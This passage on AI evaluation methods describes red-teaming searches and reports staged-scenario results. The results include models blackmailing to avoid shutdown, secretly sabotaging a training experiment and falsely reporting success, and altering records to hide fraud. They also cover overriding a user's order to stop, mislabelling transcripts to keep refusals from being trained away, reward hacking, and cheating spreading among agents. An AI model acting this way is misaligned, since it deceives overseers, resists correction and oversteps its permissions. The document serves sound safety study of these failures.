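Evaluators can also broaden a claim by changing what they search for. A red team that looks for a single prompt usually finds one that barely works or that no ordinary user would write. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for descriptions that cover many ordinary queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

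One model proposes a category, and another writes realistic queries that fit it. The target model answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a given principle, such as a rule against sexism. A filter marks down queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. The category's score is the average over its queries, so a single chance failure can't raise it much.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of finding higher-scoring categories. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, rewarding it for high scores. The other keeps a pool of the worst queries found so far, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests new queries based on the answer. Both found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries, across seven models and 12 principles. The second method usually found them faster.

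The results include failures that a tester would be unlikely to think of. For example, questions about future technology were far more likely to produce a prediction that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. This supports a claim about a class of queries, which comes much closer to describing a disposition than one jailbreak does.

To estimate how much a category matters in practice, a developer needs to know how often people send such queries:

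failures per query = share of queries in the category × failure rate within it

If a category covers one query in 100,000 and the model fails on 30% of those queries, the category accounts for 3,000 failures in a billion queries. Adding conditions to a category may raise its failure rate, but it also reduces the share of queries that qualify. The category with the highest failure rate may therefore account for fewer failures than a broader one with a lower rate.

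Picking the category with the highest failure rate out of many also brings back regression to the mean. Suppose a search tests 1,000 categories with 20 queries each, and the model's true failure rate is 5% in all of them. There is a 92% chance that at least one category will show five or more failures, a rate of at least 25%. The evaluator can remove this bias by measuring the selected category's failure rate on new queries.

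### Following up staged scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers would blackmail a user in a staged scenario to avoid being shut down. In other scenarios, models took harmful actions involving corporate espionage and murder. These tests made agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues its own aims against its instructions, widely known, but they did not establish how often anything similar would happen in ordinary work.

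Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. To find new failures, they invented situations in which a failure would do harm, had an auditing model play them out with the target model, and revised the scenarios when nothing interesting happened. They picked the clearest transcript for each case study, and ran the scenario 20 times on each model to estimate how often the behaviour recurred.

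In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training experiment and lost the argument. In the featured transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when a colleague asked direct questions.

| Model | Secret sabotage, out of 20 | 95% interval | Interference that it disclosed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
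| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 34% to 74% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 1% to 24% | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 to 16% | 13 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 to 16% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 to 16% | 7 |

The reruns show that Gemini's sabotage was not a fluke. They also put it close to the decision boundary, where small changes to the scenario could change the rate a lot. Unlike the transcript alone, the reruns also show that most of the other models interfered fairly often too, but told the team.

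Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a model with a low rate might fail in a version tailored to it. Developing the scenario against a model did not guarantee a high rate either, since Opus 4.5 never secretly sabotaged the experiment. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

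The models ranked differently in a scenario about fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro altered company records to hide evidence in six of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 and Grok 4.3 in 19. Yet Grok had one of the lowest overall rates of interference in the sabotage scenario. Helping a dishonest user is a different failure from overriding an honest one, and a model that follows instructions closely may be prone to the first but not the second.

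GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways in the fraud scenario. It altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it discovered the fraud and warned investors from the user's laptop after the user had told it to stop. A report based on a single transcript of either failure would have misled readers about the model.

In the most controlled case study, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The judges had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train the refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said that the label "compliant" would be used that way instead, the figure fell to 16.7%.

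Reversing the consequence is a better test than removing it because both versions still mention training, which shows that the direction of the effect influenced the label. The transcripts concerned surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, subjects that Claude models often object to, so the lower error rates of other companies' models may not hold on other subjects. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a label.

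### Averaging over a fixed set

Developers can compare models without tailoring scenarios to one of them by running every model on the same set. Gray Swan does this in the reward-hacking benchmark of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Reward hacking means satisfying a task's scoring rule without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

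The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. It ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap is too large to come from random sampling, and both models faced the same scenarios, so neither had an easier test.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because an average doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or always in one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, and a single scenario could account for the whole gap between it and Astra. Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios average 0.8%, so they add up to 20%, and it can't have cheated in more than about a fifth of its runs in any scenario.

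The tracker's main listing gives one average per model. Readers would learn far more from the 25 separate rates, which Gray Swan could publish without revealing the test items. It keeps those items private so that they stay out of training data.

The number of scenarios also limits what the average can show about other tasks. Suppose the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the work people give to agents, and Gemini 3.8 Flash either always cheats in a scenario or never does. The 95% interval for its overall rate would run from about 44% to 82%, however many times Gray Swan repeated each scenario. Astra usually behaved well in all 25, but it could still usually cheat on up to 11% of tasks. And the scenarios aren't a random sample, since Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to test for cheating.

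A fixed test set can leave out conditions that affect how a model behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, an effect that a benchmark testing agents one at a time would miss. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated as well. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

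Cawley (2026) quotes the broader conclusion that gives the paper its title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That conclusion may be true. Vaid found that cheating carried over to a new problem, which 70% of agents cheated on if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. But this doesn't show that cheating would carry over to a more serious problem. A model might take more care when more is at stake, or the added pressure to succeed might make it cheat more. Evaluators could find out by raising the stakes step by step in the same scenarios and measuring how the rate of cheating changes.

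### Evidence from real use

Evaluators who sample from real use don't have to ask whether invented scenarios resemble it. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT by replaying real conversations with a new model, and it has also applied the method to its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite that work's finding that models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. The figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 89% in AISI's challenges, but it suggests that models are much less suspicious during ordinary work. Rahn and colleagues' random-sampling baseline approximates real use more easily, because they trained their query generator on public collections of real queries.

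Reports from users show what goes wrong in practice, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them and rated 121 as severe and 1,468 as negligible. Nobody has verified the events, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The rate would be about 0.04% if the reports came from ten million tasks, and a thousand times lower if they came from ten billion. People are also more likely to write about a deleted database than a minor annoyance, so the share of severe cases may be wrong too.

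### What to report with a failure

A report should give the rerun rate by stating how many times evaluators reran the exact prompt and how many of those reruns failed, excluding the run that first drew attention to it. Contest organisers can build this into their rules. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, an exploit counted only if it worked in every test case for a behaviour, and 4,389 of 64,844 submissions met that standard.

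A high failure rate across reruns can depend on one phrase in the prompt. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that told GPT-6 Astra it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, Astra used the program in none of five runs. The true rate with the definition added could still be as high as 45%, but the change is far too large to be chance. It is also unclear whether the original behaviour was cheating or a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction. Evaluators should therefore test variants that remove ambiguity as well as ones that only change the style.

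Evaluators should report the spread across variants as well as the average, since an average rate of 50% could come from variants that are all on the boundary or from two groups far to either side of it.

A failure on one of the first ten prompts tried is much stronger evidence of a common problem than one found after 50,000 attempts. The evaluator's report should state how many prompts they tried, which models they used to develop the scenario, and when they stopped.

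To interpret a failure rate, readers need to know who or what judged the runs, what instructions the judge had, and how often it was wrong on cases that people had checked. They also need to know the rate's denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1% of passes on cybersecurity tasks involved cheating, and contrasts this with earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Some of the difference comes from what each audit counted.

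Kouremetis also tested instructions against cheating, which cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the rate rose in four of the 22 models. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and prompt, so a rise in a single model could easily be chance.

Evaluators also need a rule for unfinished runs. Lynch and colleagues first measured a mislabelling rate of 50.0% for Opus 4.8. The rate rose to 74.4% when they let the model finish its reasoning, because the original limit had cut off some calls before the model gave its label.

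The claim should name the situations that the evaluator sampled. AISI's results support the statement that Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs, across 100 simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the model's cyber safeguards were off. A claim that leaves out one of those conditions needs evidence from runs without it.
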